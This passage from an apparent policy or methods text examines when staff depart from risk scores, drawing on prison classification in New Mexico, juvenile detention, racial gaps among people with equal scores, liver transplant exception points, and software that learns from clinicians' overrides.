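New Mexico's prisons are an extreme case. *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* (Severson, 2024) examined the records of everyone in custody on one day in February 2024. At first classification, the final level had differed from the scored level for 520 of 688 prisoners (76 per cent), and in 480 of these cases a mandatory policy had moved the prisoner to a more restrictive level. Of the 447 people who scored at Level I, the least restrictive, only 30 were housed at that level. An earlier study by the same research centre found that prisoners who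 scored at Level II but were moved to Level III misbehaved about as often as those who stayed at Level II, so the mandatory departures were putting people under closer security than their conduct called for.

Nearly all of these were listed-category departures, so limiting staff discretion would have had almost no effect. The problem was that the categories covered so many people that the score no longer determined where most prisoners went. Checking departures against the 5 to 15 per cent range in *Objective Prison Classification* would not have revealed this problem, because that range covers only case-by-case departures.

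Frequent departures also make the rule harder to test. Severson reports that departures limited what the earlier study could conclude about New Mexico's score. An evaluation published by the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015) gives a similar warning about a juvenile detention score, because staff departed from it in 45 per cent of cases and this affected which young people would have been released.

Another warning sign is a reason for departing that repeats an item already in the score, as more than half of the reasons given by federal probation officers did. In such cases, the officer should have to explain what the score does not account for.

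Some departures happen because the recommended option does not exist. The Casey Foundation describes places that set a middle range of scores for alternatives such as home confinement before they had created any. Staff were reluctant to release children who scored in this range outright, so they often locked them up and recorded a departure. The agency needs to create the programme, or decide what should happen to these children until it does, because retraining the staff or adjusting the points would not solve the problem.

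### When departures favour one group

To see whether departures favour a group, an agency should compare people with similar scores. If staff detain 20 per cent of Black defendants and 10 per cent of white defendants against the rule's advice, the difference could arise because a larger share of the Black defendants scored just below the cut-off, where staff depart from the rule most often. Comparing people with the same score rules out that explanation.

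In Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The recommendations therefore did not help both groups equally, although people with identical scores received identical recommendations. This gap would not appear in an audit of the score alone and would be easy to miss in a statewide departure rate.

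Departures can narrow racial gaps as well as widen them. Riley cites child welfare research in which caseworkers' departures may have reduced racial disparities, and also findings that judges' departures more often favoured white defendants. The effect depends on what the rule recommends and which recommendations people reject. If a score leads to investigations of many more Black families than white ones, caseworkers will narrow the gap by rejecting some of its high scores for Black families. Judges will widen the gap if they reject lenient recommendations mainly for Black defendants.

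The size of the gap between groups at equal scores does not prove whether the departures were right or wrong. A gap may arise because the score underrates one group's risk, or because staff know something that is more common in that group. The agency should look at later outcomes for the same groups and read the reasons staff gave for departing. The Casey Foundation warns that gang membership is a risky ground, since detaining children for that alone may be biased against children of colour. It advises staff to require specific information that the particular child is likely to commit a gang-related offence if released.

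### Turning frequent reasons into scored items

If officers keep giving the same reason and the score does not include it, it is a candidate for a new item, as Dawes and colleagues proposed in 1993. To test it, the agency has to record that fact for everybody, not just for those whose level an officer changed. Suppose 1,000 people have the same score, 200 of them have recently lost their homes, and officers raised the level of 30 of the 200 for that reason. The agency can learn little about homelessness from the outcomes of those 30, because officers selected them and then supervised them more closely. But if 28 per cent of all 200 are rearrested, compared with 20 per cent of the other 800, losing a home predicts rearrest among people with the same score and probably deserves some points.

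A small agency may have too few cases to estimate the right number of points. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1980 analysis by the statistician Donald Rubin, who predicted grades at 82 law schools from applicants' college grades and admission test scores. He moved the weights calculated from each school's own data part of the way towards the average for all schools. On new data, these adjusted weights generally predicted grades better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. A probation office could do the same. If it calculates four points for losing a home from its own records and two from records elsewhere, it might use three.

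New items can cause double counting in the score itself. The Casey Foundation gives the example of a form that adds five points for a recent felony arrest, five for recently being placed on felony probation, eight for currently being on it, and three for violating its conditions. A child with one earlier felony case who misses an appointment could receive all 21 points. Since these facts nearly always occur together, designers should count only the most serious one or combine them into a single item.

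Some detention forms let staff add or subtract points for listed circumstances, instead of giving a new fact fixed points. In Santa Clara County, California, staff can change the total by up to three points. The Foundation thinks such adjustments reduce departures, because staff can take account of a child's circumstances within the form. But an adjustment can change the decision, as a departure does, without being counted in the departure rate. A child two points below the cut-off could be detained because of an adjustment, so the agency should track these cases as well.

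When departures follow a pattern for a whole group, the score may need different items for that group. Many prison scores came from research on men and rated women as more dangerous in custody than they were. For years, agencies commonly had staff correct for this by departing from the score for women. The National Institute of Corrections regards that as a short-term remedy at best, because it replaces tested risk factors with staff opinion. It recommends developing and testing separate scores for women.

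New Mexico's researchers proposed revising the items as well as cutting back mandatory departures. They wanted to raise the points for being 21 or younger from two to eight, because youth predicted violence more strongly than the old points reflected. They would also count gang membership, escapes and violence in custody over the past three years instead of ten, and drop a drug item that did not predict serious violence. Severson rescored the current prisoners using the new items. If scores alone decided placement, the new items would change the level of 28 per cent of men at first classification. But compared with their actual placements, 88 per cent of these men would move, and three quarters of all the men would move down to Level I. Most of the change would therefore come from ending the departures rather than from revising the items.

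An agency should test a revised rule before relying on it. The Institute recommends having several staff members rescore 25 to 50 cases. If they agree on the final level in fewer than 90 per cent of cases, it recommends retraining them or clarifying the instructions. The federal parole examiners would have fallen just below that threshold, since their ranges matched the researchers' in 86 of 100 hearings. The Institute also advises agencies to revalidate their scores every three to five years.

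The Casey Foundation recommends following at least 100 released children and treats a failure rate below 10 per cent as a pass. But if five of 100 fail, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent, so a busy centre should follow more than 100. A very low failure rate is a reason to consider releasing more children, since the rule may be detaining many who would have behaved well.

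### Exception points for liver transplants

The American system for allocating donated livers shows what can happen when an agency gives exceptions a fixed value and keeps correcting that value. Since February 2002, the system has ranked patients mainly by their MELD score, which uses blood tests to estimate their risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The score works badly for some patients with liver cancer. Their livers may still function well, giving them a low score, but their tumours may grow until a transplant can no longer cure them.

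The national transplant network therefore gave these patients standard exception scores of 24 for a single small tumour and 29 for somewhat more advanced disease, to match estimated three-month risks of 15 and 30 per cent. A patient with a MELD score of 10 and the more advanced disease would wait as if his score were 29. This is a listed-category departure with a fixed score for each category, so two patients in the same category received the same priority.

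Waiting-list data soon showed that the two values were too generous. Patients with cancer received livers much faster than others, and fewer of them died or became too ill for a transplant than expected for their points. In 2003 the network lowered the values to 20 and 24. It then ended the exception for the smallest tumours and lowered the other value to 22.

Analysts have to compare how many patients in the two groups drop out per month of waiting, not just in total, because patients who get a liver sooner spend less time at risk of dying on the list. On such measures, cancer patients still had an advantage after the cuts, and since 2015 the network has generally made them wait six months before their extra points begin. The delay also gives doctors time to see whether a tumour is growing so aggressively that a transplant would probably fail.

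Patients with rarer conditions had to ask one of 11 regional boards for extra points, and the boards differed in how readily they agreed. The network later wrote standard criteria for several of these conditions. In 2019 it replaced the regional boards with a national one and tied most standard exceptions to the median score at which patients were receiving transplants, usually setting them three points below it. The exceptions therefore rise automatically with the scores needed for a transplant.

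The network could learn from its exceptions because it recorded the disease behind each one and followed every patient on the list. If doctors had moved cancer patients up the list by whatever amount seemed right, nobody could have determined whether a score of 29 was too high. Patients whose conditions do not fit the standard criteria still receive case-by-case review. A departure clause is hardest to replace in these cases.

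### Limiting or removing the clause

Some people do seem to use private information well, as the better bail judges did, but an agency that wants to let only such people depart from the rule will need a long time to identify them. An officer who makes five departures a year will have made 20 after four years. If she had tossed a coin each time, she would still have had a one-in-four chance of being right in at least 12 of them. A good or bad record over so few cases is therefore weak evidence of how well she judges risk.

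Limiting the clause by type of case is usually easier than limiting it by officer, because an agency can examine all officers' departures on one ground together. An agency with 400 departures for mental illness can learn within a year or two whether they help. It can then keep the grounds that do well, require a supervisor's approval for doubtful ones and drop those that do harm. It could also require an officer with a poor record to get a supervisor's approval for any departure.

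Removing the clause makes sense if departures made for each of the common reasons have done harm and the agency has another way to deal with rare emergencies. The agency should then watch for staff who change answers on the form to get the result they want. This may be happening if many more people than before score just below a cut-off and many fewer just above it. Having a second person rescore a random sample of files would help to find out. The agency should also keep a way for staff to report important facts that the score leaves out, because it will no longer learn about them from departures.

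### Learning from departures automatically

A computer could also revise the rule directly from departures. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose this for software that recommends treatments to clinicians. Each time a clinician chooses a different treatment from the one recommended, the software would treat the choice as evidence about which is better. Companies train chatbots in a similar way, using people's choices between two answers.

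Software that learns from clinicians' departures may learn their mistakes. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 primary-care clinicians whose software correctly recommends a heart-failure drug. Thirty-five of them have never prescribed it and do not feel confident enough to start, so they reject the recommendation and refer the patient to a specialist. Software that simply counted their choices would rate the drug a poor recommendation and stop suggesting it. A model trained on federal probation officers' departures would likewise have learned to raise the levels of many people who were rarely rearrested.

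Singh and colleagues propose sorting departures by cause and giving more weight to skilled clinicians. If a patient has told the doctor that he is not taking his medicine, the software needs that fact in its data. If the doctor agreed with the recommendation but had no time to act on it, the software should ignore the departure. If each of the 35 unconfident clinicians counts a quarter as much as each of the 15 who accepted the drug, their combined weight is 8.75 against 15, and the software keeps recommending the drug.

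But clinicians do not label their departures this way, so the software has to infer both the cause of each departure and the clinician's skill. Its estimate of skill would depend partly on how well the clinician's choices agree with its existing assumptions, which is circular. Singh and colleagues would therefore check the result against patients' later outcomes. They accept that this requires careful causal analysis, since sicker patients may get different treatment and also do worse. They also warn that if the most skilled clinicians share a mistaken habit, giving their choices more weight will reinforce it.

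Once the software stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or reject that recommendation, so a mistaken change may go unnoticed. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing dropped recommendations and comparing them with medical guidelines. They developed the proposal while working with a live system but have not yet published results showing whether the proposal works.
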